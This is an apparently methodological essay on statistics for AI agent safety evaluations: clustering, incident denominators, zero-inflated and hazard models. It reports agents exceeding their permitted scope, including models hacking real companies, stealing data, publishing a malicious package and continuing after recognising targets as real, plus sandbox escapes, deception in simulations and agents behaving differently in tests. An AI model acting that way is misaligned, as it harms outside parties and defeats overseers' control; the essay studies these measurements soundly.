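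The causal reading is doubtful because nobody assigned curiosity to the agents. An agent that has drifted into exploring may both open spare files and go outside its folder, without one causing the other. Adjusting for the model does not remove such differences between agents that share a model. Using agents that were never curious as the comparison group may make the problem worse, because they are likely to be the least exploratory.

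Curiosity fell from 32% of runs in the first six tasks to 19% in the last twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. The steady probing rate does not rule out a causal link. If a quarter of probing depended on curiosity, the fall would have lowered the probing rate by only about two percentage points, a change too small for this study to detect reliably. A better test would remove the spare files for a random half of the agents and compare how often each half probed.

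### Nine models or 200 agents

Two agents on the same model began with the same tasks, the same tools and an empty notebook. If they behave almost identically, the second adds little information. There were about 22 agents per model, so the 72 that probed are roughly equal in number to all the agents on three models. Jiang and Colditz do not report results by model, and their totals are consistent with three models supplying nearly all the probing agents. In that case, the estimate for models in general would be based on three models out of nine, with an exact interval of 7% to 70%. Treating the agents as independent gives 72 out of 200, with an interval of 29% to 43%.

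Their second cohort suggests how alike such agents can be. In it, 106 agents on the same nine models each completed 20 tasks, and about 30% of answers were wrong or missing. When two agents on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. Independent answers with that error rate would differ in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs, so the correlation is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. Part of this correlation arises because some tasks are hard for every model, and probing may not be correlated to the same degree as wrong answers. Still, assuming that the correlation for probing is near zero would be rash.

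Clustering by agent suits a claim about this mix of nine models. A claim about a tenth model rests on at most nine independent units, and perhaps fewer, because some of the nine share a developer. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) raises a similar concern about public entries on a coding benchmark, many of which share a base model. A claim about other kinds of work would rest on 18 tasks, all data analysis.

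The odds ratio's interval would include 1, meaning no association, if the standard error were just 13% larger. Adjusting for the model removes differences in how often models probe, but not differences in how strongly curiosity is associated with probing. If that association varies much between models, an analysis meant to apply to models in general could easily widen the interval by that much.

### Repeated runs in other evaluations

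Most measurements of ρ concern repeated attempts at the same task, and they record success instead of unsafe behaviour. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 models five times each, collecting single answers rather than agent runs. About 80% of problems were solved either every time or never, so ρ was high (median 0.74). Treating each model's 495 attempts as independent would give an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. In simulations, such intervals contained the true rate only 60% to 72% of the time.

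However, the pooled interval is about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about only those 99 problems, because their difficulty is fixed and the only chance variation comes from the model's inconsistency.

With more repeats, pooling understates the uncertainty about new problems even more. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question. GPT-4o with web search answered 22.7% correctly on the 53 easiest questions of GAIA, a test of tool use. Treating the 3,392 attempts as independent gives a margin of 1.4, but their reported interval has a margin of 8.7 percentage points.

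In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents through the same 500 tasks ten times, collecting 60,000 runs. Each agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst pass. Variation persisted even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's output. One agent succeeded in 34.4% of its attempts on average. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the agent would have solved 88% of tasks at least once in five tries and 0.5% of them all five times. It actually solved 53% at least once and 15.5% all five times. The same assumption here would give an estimate of 194 probing agents when there are 72.

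Clustering can also be weak. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the memory that agents write for themselves, reports a ρ of 0.077 and a design effect of 1.69 across 360 runs on 36 facts. In public results on a coding benchmark, Qiu found a median ρ of 0.034 between tasks from the same software repository.

| Study | Cluster | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Colditz | Agent, 18 runs | 0.35 to 0.92 (limits from the totals) |
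| Zhou and colleagues | Problem, 5 attempts | 0.59 to 0.95 across 14 models |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | Question, 64 attempts | 0.30 to 0.77 across two models and three levels |
| *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* | Fact, 10 runs | 0.077 |
| Qiu | Software repository, many tasks | 0.034 (median) |

Evaluators need to estimate ρ for a rare incident from data on that incident, rather than take a ρ for task success from this table. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves that the correlation relevant to a cutoff depends on where the cutoff lies. In one example, 1,000 rows of document data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile. The extreme values were less clustered in that example, but Noonan shows that this need not hold in general.

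### Intervals when clusters are few

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when clusters are few, and *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) derives the exact size of the bias to correct for it. The Bayesian model that did best in the 2025 comparison by Bowyer and colleagues is a beta-binomial that treats both the mean and the sum α + β as unknown and averages over their plausible values. It had an advantage because they simulated their data from the same model.

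A simpler remedy is to adjust the effective sample size for the number of clusters. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, multiplies it by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding value from the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are clusters. The factor is 0.99 for 200 agents, which changes almost nothing, and 0.72 for nine models. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, this adjustment raised the coverage of one 95% interval from 93.0% to 94.7%.

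The wild cluster bootstrap is another option for regressions. It simulates data with no effect by randomly flipping the signs of the deviations in each cluster together, and checks how often such data give a result as strong as the real one. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), which had 22 task clusters, the method raised a p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018. The finding remained significant, but a borderline one might not have been. With nine models as the clusters, there are only 2^9 = 512 combinations of signs, so even this method gives coarse p-values.

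No method can produce a reliable interval from one or two clusters without outside data. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 coding tasks from two repositories and resampled whole repositories to get a 95% interval, which contained the true score only 53% of the time. With a single repository the interval never contained the true score, because there were no other repositories to resample. Qiu then took ρ from earlier evaluations on the same benchmark and multiplied the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage to 94% or 95%.

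The method worked less well for estimating the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts. On mathematics problems drawn from ten templates, the widened interval had only 76% coverage. This matters because safety work often depends on the chance of at least one incident in a series of runs. Borrowing ρ also requires a suitable source, since it ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 between systems on the same tasks in Qiu's coding data.

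In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) advises safety testers not to put an effective sample size into the exact binomial formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the raw counts alongside a beta-binomial or GEE interval. The second interval requires data from each cluster, which developers rarely publish. In its report on Claude 2, for example, Anthropic said that four of 328 test prompts produced a harmful response. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but Anthropic did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can estimate the share of prompts affected but not the rate at which users would receive harmful responses. Jiang and Colditz give both totals. If they also gave the number of affected runs for each of the 200 agents, readers could calculate ρ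 instead of only bounding it.

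## Three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs

Every agent in Jiang and Colditz's study could probe on every task. In evaluations of rarer incidents, many runs offer no opportunity for the incident, and including them in the denominator makes an agent look safer than it is.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own hacking exercises for runs in which a Claude model had reached the internet when it should not have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 runs. In each incident, a model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. The three incidents involved six runs, because Claude attacked the same company in four runs of one exercise.

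All three incidents occurred in exercises from one outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models could access the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

### How the three models differed

Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the four runs against one company. Irregular had given the exercise's fictional target the same name as a real company. When the model could not break into the simulated target, it found the real company online and took passwords and several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it identified the system as real and continued the attack.

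Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had noted early on that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that everything was simulated. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it identified the company as real.

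The research model was the newest of the three, so the pattern fits the idea that newer models behave better, but Anthropic warns against relying on this because three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. In September Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had recognised the real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. Its original decision to stop may therefore have been luck. One stop in one run is compatible with any true stopping rate from 2.5% to 100%.

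Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It now attributes the incidents partly to the models' biased reasoning about the evidence and their recklessness in pursuing the task.

### Why "one in 47,002" is a poor rate

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of one per 47,002 runs. The exact Poisson interval is like the exact binomial one, but it bounds the expected count instead of a probability. The limits are 0.62 and 8.77 for a count of three, and 2.20 and 13.06 for a count of six.

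| What is counted | Rate | Exact 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three incidents | 1 in 47,002 runs | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,100 |
| Six affected runs | 1 in 23,501 runs | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |

Counting runs makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The ends of the second interval differ by a factor of 6, compared with 14 for the first, but four of the six runs went wrong for the same reason. The exercise used a fictional company with a real company's name, so these runs are closer to one observation than to four. Estimating how often Opus 4.7 makes this mistake would also require the number of times it attempted that exercise, since four affected runs out of four would be much more alarming than four out of 400.

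The three incidents also share a cause. The models reached the internet by different routes (Mythos 5 used login details it found during the task, and the research model went through the machines it was attacking), but the same misunderstanding had left all the routes open. A Poisson model with a mean of three gives a 5% chance that a similar review would find no incidents. If instead a fault of this kind exists during one review period in five and then produces 15 incidents on average, the long-run mean is still three, but at least 80% of reviews would find nothing. A clean review next year would then be weak evidence that the agents had improved.

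The denominator is an even bigger problem, because Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 runs had a live path to the internet. These are the runs in which it believed that Claude could have obtained internet access, and in most of its hacking exercises the environment is not connected. The next table shows how the rate depends on the number of runs with a live path, treating the six runs as independent.

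| Runs with a live path | Share of those runs affected | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 | 0.004% | 0.002% to 0.009% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.02% to 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% to 1.3% |
| 100 | 6% | 2.2% to 12.6% |

The rate differs by a factor of 1,410 between the first and last rows, so not knowing the denominator matters far more than the small number of incidents.

Later searches showed how arbitrary the published denominator is. While assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic discovered that the July search had missed a set of runs with internet access. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system. This brought the total to four incidents across seven runs, all in the same partner's exercises. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated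 to hacking, and found no other case as severe. The calculated rate was then one in 120 million, lower than July's by a factor of more than 2,500 in September, even though the number of incidents had risen.

The numerator also depends on how severe behaviour must be to count as an incident. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four milder kinds of behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. A review with a lower threshold would have counted more than four incidents.

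A simulation gives some idea of the rate when every run offers the opportunity. Anthropic built exercises with a realistic simulated internet that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary exercises, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly concluded that the environment was fake. Those flaws could inflate the rates several times over, but they can hardly explain the gap between 82% and 0.004%.

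### Structural zeros and chance zeros

A run may have no incidents because the sandbox was sealed, in which case an agent that needed an open connection to attack could not have done so, whatever its tendencies. Statisticians call this a structural zero. If the connection was open and the agent stayed within its task, the result is a chance zero, and only chance zeros are evidence that the agent behaves well.

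Whether a zero is structural depends on the incident. A sealed sandbox rules out attacks through a connection that someone left open, but not an escape through an unknown software flaw, which is how OpenAI's models got out. Runs in sealed sandboxes are the right denominator for the rate of escapes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports no such escapes to outside resources among the recent internal evaluations the company ran inside its sandbox tooling.

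The zero-inflated Poisson model includes both kinds of zero. With probability π, a run offers no opportunity and its count is zero. Otherwise the count follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ:

P(X = 0) = π + (1 − π) · e^(−λ),

P(X = k) = (1 − π) · e^(−λ) · λ^k / k! for k ≥ 1.

The mean is (1 − π)λ, and the variance-to-mean ratio is 1 + πλ. Here π describes the environments, and λ describes what the agent does when it has the opportunity. Better sandboxes raise only π, and training that makes the agent more cautious lowers only λ.

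The hurdle model splits the counts differently. A run has at least one incident with probability q, and a Poisson distribution without its zeros determines how many incidents such a run has:

P(X = 0) = 1 − q,

P(X = k) = q · e^(−λ) · λ^k / (k! · (1 − e^(−λ))) for k ≥ 1.

Here q is the share of runs affected, and λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) is the average number of incidents per affected run. The model suits an evaluator who thinks first and further violations have different causes. But it doesn't separate runs where the agent had no opportunity for a violation from runs where it had one and committed none, so q depends on both opportunity and behaviour. For example, sealing half of the open sandboxes would halve q without making the agent safer.

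When counts include more zeros than a Poisson model predicts, the two models fit them equally well, because setting q = (1 − π)(1 − e^(−λ)) turns one into the other. The choice between them therefore depends on what the parameters should mean.

Neither model can be used to recover the missing denominator from Anthropic's July counts. In the zero-inflated model, the ratio of runs with two incidents to runs with one is λ/2, so estimating λ depends on runs with several incidents. If each of the six affected runs counts as one incident, no run has more than one. The maximum likelihood estimate of π is then 0, which would mean that all 141,006 runs had a live path. The 95% interval is little more help, because it extends from about 13 runs with a live path to all 141,006.

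### Two models that fit the same counts

More incidents would not necessarily solve the problem. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 runs, 90% are sealed (π = 0.9) and the rest average 0.2 incidents each (λ = 0.2), so the overall mean is 0.02. A negative binomial model with a shape parameter k of 0.111 has the same mean and variance, but in that model incident rates vary between runs and no runs are sealed.

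| | Zero-inflated Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Expected runs with 0 incidents | 9,819 | 9,818 |
| Expected runs with 1 | 164 | 166 |
| Expected runs with 2 | 16 | 14 |
| Expected runs with 3 or more | 1 | 2 |
| Share affected now | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Share affected if runs are 10 times as long | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| Share affected if runs are 100 times as long | 10.0% | 27.9% |
| Share affected if every sandbox is open | 18.1% | 1.8% |

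An analyst with 10,000 runs could not tell which model is right. The counts would favour the right model by 20 to 1 only after roughly 90,000 runs.

But the forecasts diverge when exposure changes. In the zero-inflated model, the share of affected runs can never exceed the 10% that are open, however long the runs are. In the negative binomial model, every run has some risk, so the share keeps rising as runs get longer. The forecasts differ most if the evaluator opens all the sandboxes, as AISI did when it deliberately gave its agents internet access. The zero-inflated model then predicts ten times as many affected runs, while an analyst using the negative binomial model would predict no change, because that model has no parameter for opportunity.

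Even the forecast of 18.1% rests on the assumption that the extra zeros came from runs in sealed sandboxes, which the counts cannot confirm. If they came instead from tasks that gave the agent no reason to leave its scope, opening the sandboxes would change little. An analyst can tell which explanation is right by checking the sandboxes, but not by comparing how well different distributions fit the counts.

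### Separating a hurdle from the score beyond it

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) apply the same separation to task performance in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. They gave coding agents four scientific tasks that involved operating a published specialist model, and ran each configuration of the agent (a combination of instructions, time limit, language model and other settings) five times. For each completed run, they recorded whether the score beat that of a trivial answer by a set margin. They call this a hurdle and report it separately from the score. They measure success instead of incidents and do not use a count model.

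The share of completed runs that failed the hurdle ranged from 0.5% on a DNA classification task to 53.8% on a task that involved estimating redshift, a measure of distance, from images of galaxies. The high failure rate on the galaxy task is hard to see in the average score because the language model alone did so badly. On average, the agents closed 75% of the gap between the language model alone and the specialist model, but giving the same average value for every galaxy would have closed 78%.

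Including failed runs also lowered the intraclass correlation. Differences between configurations explained 39.4% of the variance in scores across all completed runs, but 46.1% among runs that cleared the hurdle. A study of incident severity within affected runs should therefore not use a correlation estimated from data that include clean runs.

Repeating each configuration also helped to show whether an agent that failed to finish a run could have finished it. In 42% of configurations, Wiedmann and colleagues saw the agent finish in some runs and not in others, so finishing was possible. Five repeats are enough for such a common outcome but provide very little information about a rare incident, because five runs without an incident are compatible with a true incident rate of up to 45%.

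### Recording opportunity for each run

Evaluators can fix this by recording, for each run, whether the incident could have happened. They can then split the overall rate into the share of runs with an opportunity and the share of those that ended in an attack. If 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had a live path, these shares were 0.7% and 0.6%. When a partner fixes its sandboxes, the first share falls, but the second still applies to any sandbox that someone leaves open by mistake.

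Much of the necessary information comes from checks evaluators should make anyway. Anthropic now asks outside partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, to confirm that the exercise is solvable, to tell the model what is out of scope, and to monitor network activity during the run. Anthropic presents these as safety measures, but if partners saved the result of each check with the run, they would also have the denominator for an incident rate.

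Recording only whether each run had an opportunity for an incident may not be enough, because the opportunity can arise partway through. The research model looked for other targets after its assigned machine shut down automatically at 24 hours. A run that ended after 20 hours never reached that situation, even if it had an open connection. In such cases the evaluator should record how long the opportunity lasted and model incidents per hour of opportunity.

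The evaluator should also separate conditions that the environment imposed from those that the agent created. The early version of Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by giving it an address that another machine was using. It then tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. If the evaluator counts only runs with an unreachable target, the rate leaves out the agent's part in making it unreachable. Counting only runs in which the agent contacted the internet also leaves out runs in which it had a connection but never tried it, which count in the agent's favour.

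For some incidents, the natural unit of opportunity is a decision. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, examine what OpenAI's agents do when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, so they can compare tests with real use even if such moments are much more common in tests. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or not, changed the results substantially. Even a rate per opportunity may therefore not carry over from tests to real use, because the agent's understanding of the task also affects its behaviour.

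## Whether one failure leads to the next

Recording opportunity helps explain why some runs have no incidents, but not why an affected run has several. The worst run in AISI's exercise apparently had seven. The first may have made the others more likely (state dependence), for instance by giving the agent an account that it then used again. Or something present from the start, such as a task the agent could not solve by permitted means, may have made the run prone to all seven (heterogeneity).

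### Two explanations for the same counts

Greenwood and Yule faced this problem in 1920 when they studied accidents among munitions workers, a few of whom had many accidents while most had none. They assumed that each worker had a constant accident rate drawn from a gamma distribution, which gives a negative binomial distribution of accident counts. In 1923 Eggenberger and Pólya derived the same distribution without assuming any differences between individuals. In their model, someone draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls, then returns it with extra balls of the same colour, so each red ball drawn makes red more likely on the next draw. If each run is an urn and each red draw is an incident, all runs start with the same incident probability and later differ only because of chance in earlier draws. The number of red balls in a fixed number of draws is beta-binomial, and it approaches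 the negative binomial when there are many draws and reds are rare.

In a related model of state dependence, every run starts at the same incident rate a, and each incident adds b to the rate. With the length of a run as the unit of time, the number of incidents per run is negative binomial with shape parameter a/b and mean (a/b)(e^b − 1). Matching the shape of 0.077 and mean of 0.156 fitted to AISI's counts requires a ≈ 0.085 and b ≈ 1.11, so the first incident would multiply a run's rate by 14. The same counts are fitted equally well by a model in which incidents don't affect each other but runs have different incident rates from the start.

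The two explanations predict different results when someone halts a run and then restarts the task. Halting AISI's ten affected runs at their first incident would have prevented nine of the 19 incidents under either explanation, but the task usually still has to be done. If the proneness lies in the task or the prompt, the new run is prone too, and the fitted model predicts an average of 1.3 incidents per restarted run. If the first incident raised the risk, a new run starts at the original rate and averages 0.16. Halting and restarting, with no further halts, would therefore leave about 23 incidents under heterogeneity and 12 under state dependence.

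A study of task failures suggests that both situations are common. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace the original fault in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

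### Order, repeated runs and planted events

The order of incidents can help to separate the explanations. If each run has a constant rate, half of all incidents should fall in the first half of a run. In the state-dependent model fitted to AISI's counts, only 37% do. With 19 incidents, that means about seven in the first half instead of nine or ten, a difference too small to detect. Regression models for recurrent events, which medical statisticians use for repeated side effects, make fuller use of this order. But order does not help in Pólya's urn, where every sequence with the same number of red balls is equally likely. Even a complete record of the draws cannot be distinguished from draws from urns that differed at the start and never changed.

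Running the same task several times can help show whether some tasks are more prone to incidents than others. If they are, two runs of a prone task will tend to have similar outcomes. Under pure state dependence, where incidents cluster only because one makes the next more likely, each run starts afresh, and repeating a task that went wrong is no more likely to produce an incident than running any other task. Similar outcomes show that tasks differ, but one incident could still lead to another within each run. Comparing repeated runs also misses proneness that arises by chance in a single run, for example from an early misreading of the instructions.

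The strongest test is to write a failure into the agent's history and see what follows. The experimenter then decides which runs contain an earlier failure, so runs prone to failure are no more likely than others to have one. Jiang and Colditz lacked this control because they could only observe the agents' curiosity as it arose.

### Errors planted in a model's own history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran such an experiment with simple arithmetic. They gave a model a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in the first experiment, had made at least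 one mistake in more than half of its runs.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as runs went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just due to earlier errors carrying forward in the total. The two remaining possible explanations were that the conversation had become long or that it contained the model's own mistakes.

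To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of conversation length, researchers rewrote a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the conversation was the same length, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the planted errors.

When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, but larger models lost less. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfect. Errors in the history lowered accuracy even in these very large models, and more errors lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a text full of mistakes.

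Earlier errors did not make later ones more likely in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. At turn 100, these models were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. The training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. It may also matter that the software deletes earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the model works out each turn afresh. Prompting models without this training to write out their reasoning did not remove the effect, and asking models to recheck earlier answers gave mixed results. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, but this is an option only for tasks that don't depend on older information.

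Sinha and colleagues observed self-conditioning, where a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, in task errors rather than unsafe acts. A model that gets more sums wrong after earlier mistakes does not necessarily become more likely to delete files or deceive people. Safety training also teaches models to break off a harmful course of action, a safeguard that doesn't apply to arithmetic errors. Most agents now reason before acting, which may protect them from self-conditioning, but the study showed this for only one family of reasoning models.

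They also read another group's annotations of failed runs on more realistic tasks, looking by hand for descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes. By their estimate, about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resemble self-conditioning. Nobody planted the errors in these runs, so an agent that repeated a mistake may have had a task it could not do. The share of failures that self-conditioning caused could therefore be much smaller.

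### Unsafe acts planted in a history

Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, planted unsafe acts instead of wrong sums. Each of the 100 scenarios describes three harmful actions already taken and offers four options for the next, two safe and two unsafe. In one, a student has found, bought and studied a leaked exam, and can now report it, hand it over for a ruling, keep using it or share the answers.

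Under a neutral instruction to choose an action, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe option, so the upper bound on each model's rate of unsafe choices is 3% in scenarios like these. Three unsafe acts in the history did not lead these models to continue acting unsafely, even with reasoning switched off. Other models did much worse, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which chose an unsafe option in 76% of scenarios. That figure alone does not show that the history caused these choices, because the model might have chosen unsafe options as often after a safe history.

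The results changed when Rodríguez Salgado added a sentence telling the model to stay consistent with the strategy in its history. The four models that had been perfect chose an unsafe option in 91% to 98% of scenarios. With the same sentence and an entirely safe history, no model did so in more than 8%. One planted unsafe act raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of unsafe choices from 4% to 100%. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one act and 98% after two, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below after one and reached 76% after two.

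Earlier unsafe acts do cause later ones under that instruction. But the instruction practically asks for this, so the result reflects obedience as much as any tendency for unsafe behaviour to continue by itself. It is most relevant to agents told to carry on with an approach already under way, perhaps one that another agent started. The test also involved a single choice from a menu, whereas in a long run with real tools, an earlier act can change what the agent is able to do next.

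### A two-state model

With strong state dependence, there can be many more incidents than affected runs. In a simple model of this, each run has 100 steps. At each step, an agent that has behaved safely so far commits an unsafe act with probability 0.0005. After its first unsafe act, it commits another in 20% of the remaining steps.

Unsafe acts occur in 1 − 0.9995^100, or 4.9%, of runs. In an affected run, the first unsafe act comes about halfway through on average, and ten more follow in the roughly 50 steps that remain. That makes about 11 unsafe acts per affected run and 0.54 per run overall. A Poisson model with the same mean would predict that 41% of runs are affected.

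The table also includes a model with no state dependence. In this model, 4.9% of tasks are prone to unsafe acts from the start, and an agent commits an unsafe act in 11% of its steps on those tasks.

| | First incident raises the risk | Some tasks prone from the start | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per run | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Share of runs affected | 4.9% | 4.9% | 41% |
| Incidents per affected run | 11 | 11 | 1.3 |
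| Median step of the first incident, in affected runs | 50 | 6 | 44 |
| Chance that a restarted run is affected again | 4.9% | almost 100% | 41% |

An evaluator who reports only the number of runs, affected runs and incidents cannot tell the first two columns apart. Knowing the step at which the first incident occurred in each affected run would distinguish them after a few such runs, and so would restarting the affected tasks.

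### Hazards and Kaplan-Meier curves

The share of runs affected depends on the hazard, which is the probability that the first incident happens at a given step if none has happened before. In the two-state model the hazard is 0.05%, about a tenth of the average rate of incidents per step. With h₁, h₂ and so on as the hazards at successive steps,

P(no incident in n steps) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

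This formula does not require independent steps, because each hazard is conditional on a clean history. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* to prove that if the hazard never falls below ε, at least a fraction 1 − (1 − ε)^n of runs will be affected within n opportunities.

The hazard can rise during a run even if no incident has occurred yet. Shen and colleagues tested whether agents forget safety rules when the user resumes a task after a long unrelated conversation. For example, a user might have asked to approve any deletion of emails. They ran 103 scenarios five times each. In 11.5% of the matched pairs (95% interval 6.4% to 17.1%, clustered by scenario), GPT-5.5 followed the rule when the new request repeated it but broke it when the rule appeared only earlier in the conversation. An increase in first incidents late in long runs may therefore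 reflect forgotten rules and is not in itself evidence of state dependence.

The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates the share of runs still without an incident at each step, even when runs have different lengths. At each step s, the analyst counts the runs that are still going without an incident, nₛ, and the number that have their first incident there, dₛ, and multiplies:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dₛ/nₛ) over all steps s up to t.

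Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs have their first incident in the first 50 steps, 600 finish without one at step 50, and 10 of the remaining 390 have their first incident by step 100. With the steps grouped into these two blocks, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 0.99 × (1 − 10/390) ≈ 0.965, so about 3.5% of 100-step runs would have at least one incident. Dividing 20 by 1,000 gives only 2% because it treats the 600 shorter runs as if they had completed 100 steps without an incident. The 3.5% figure is too high if the shorter runs ended early because their tasks were easy and gave the agent little reason to act unsafely.

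Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied these methods to 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps. At each step, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. The event was taking the small reward, which is a sign of impatience rather than an unsafe act. They plotted Kaplan-Meier curves and fitted a discrete-time hazard model. This model is a logistic regression in which the log-odds of taking the reward at a given step are the sum of a term for that step and terms for the language model and the experimental conditions.

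The reported initial claim rate is 6.2% and the total is 17.6%. If the initial rate refers to the first step, the hazard averaged only about 0.7% per step over the other 19. Waiting once may make an agent more likely to wait again, but the drop could also reflect differences among the eight language models. Some, such as Llama-3.1-8B, had a spike of early claims. Once those runs ended, the runs still going came disproportionately from models less prone to claim early.

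### Why a constant hazard can seem to fall

Statisticians call such unobserved differences in how prone runs are to failure "frailty". A common model multiplies a shared baseline hazard by a factor that is high for some runs and low for others. The next table covers 500 runs on hard tasks and 500 on easy tasks, with constant hazards of 5% and 0.1% per step, respectively.

| Step | Runs without an incident, hard tasks | Runs without an incident, easy tasks | Hazard across all of them |
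|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 2.55% |
| 21 | 179 | 490 | 1.41% |
| 51 | 38 | 476 | 0.47% |
| 101 | 3 | 452 | 0.13% |

The overall hazard falls by 95% even though the hazard for each task stays constant. An evaluator who did not know which tasks were hard might conclude that agents become safer the longer they work, and so reduce monitoring late in the run. Runs on hard tasks would still be as dangerous then as they were at the start.

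The two models fitted to AISI's counts differ in how the hazard of a first incident changes during a run. In the model where some runs are more prone to incidents from the start, the hazard falls from 0.156 to 0.052 per run-length over the run, because the runs still without an incident are increasingly the less prone ones. The hazard stays at 0.085 in the model where all runs start alike and incidents lead to more incidents.

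Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) give a real example of misleading averages in *SafetyDrift*. They ran a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 tasks, collected 357 runs, and rated the risk level at each step by the data and tools the agent had used so far. Across all tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, but an agent at the more serious "critical" level had only a 30% chance. This happened because the mild level was especially common in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, compared with only 3% to 4% of runs in system administration and debugging. Within each kind of task, a higher risk level meant a higher chance of a violation.

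The technical tasks made up 44% of all runs but 88% of those without a violation (151 of 171). Most of the evidence about agents that stay safe for a long time therefore comes from tasks where violations were rare to begin with.

### What two runs of one task reveal

The same problem affects research on how long a task AI agents can complete. Analysts plot the success rate against the time a human needs for each task, and some fitted curves seem to show that the hazard of failure falls as the agent works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards would also produce such curves, and that even a rising hazard is compatible with them.

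Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If a task of length t has a constant hazard λ, one run succeeds with probability e^(−λt). Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same hazard. If the hazard is constant within every task, the share of tasks solved in both runs should equal the success rate on tasks of double the length. A higher share suggests a rising hazard, and a lower share suggests a falling one.

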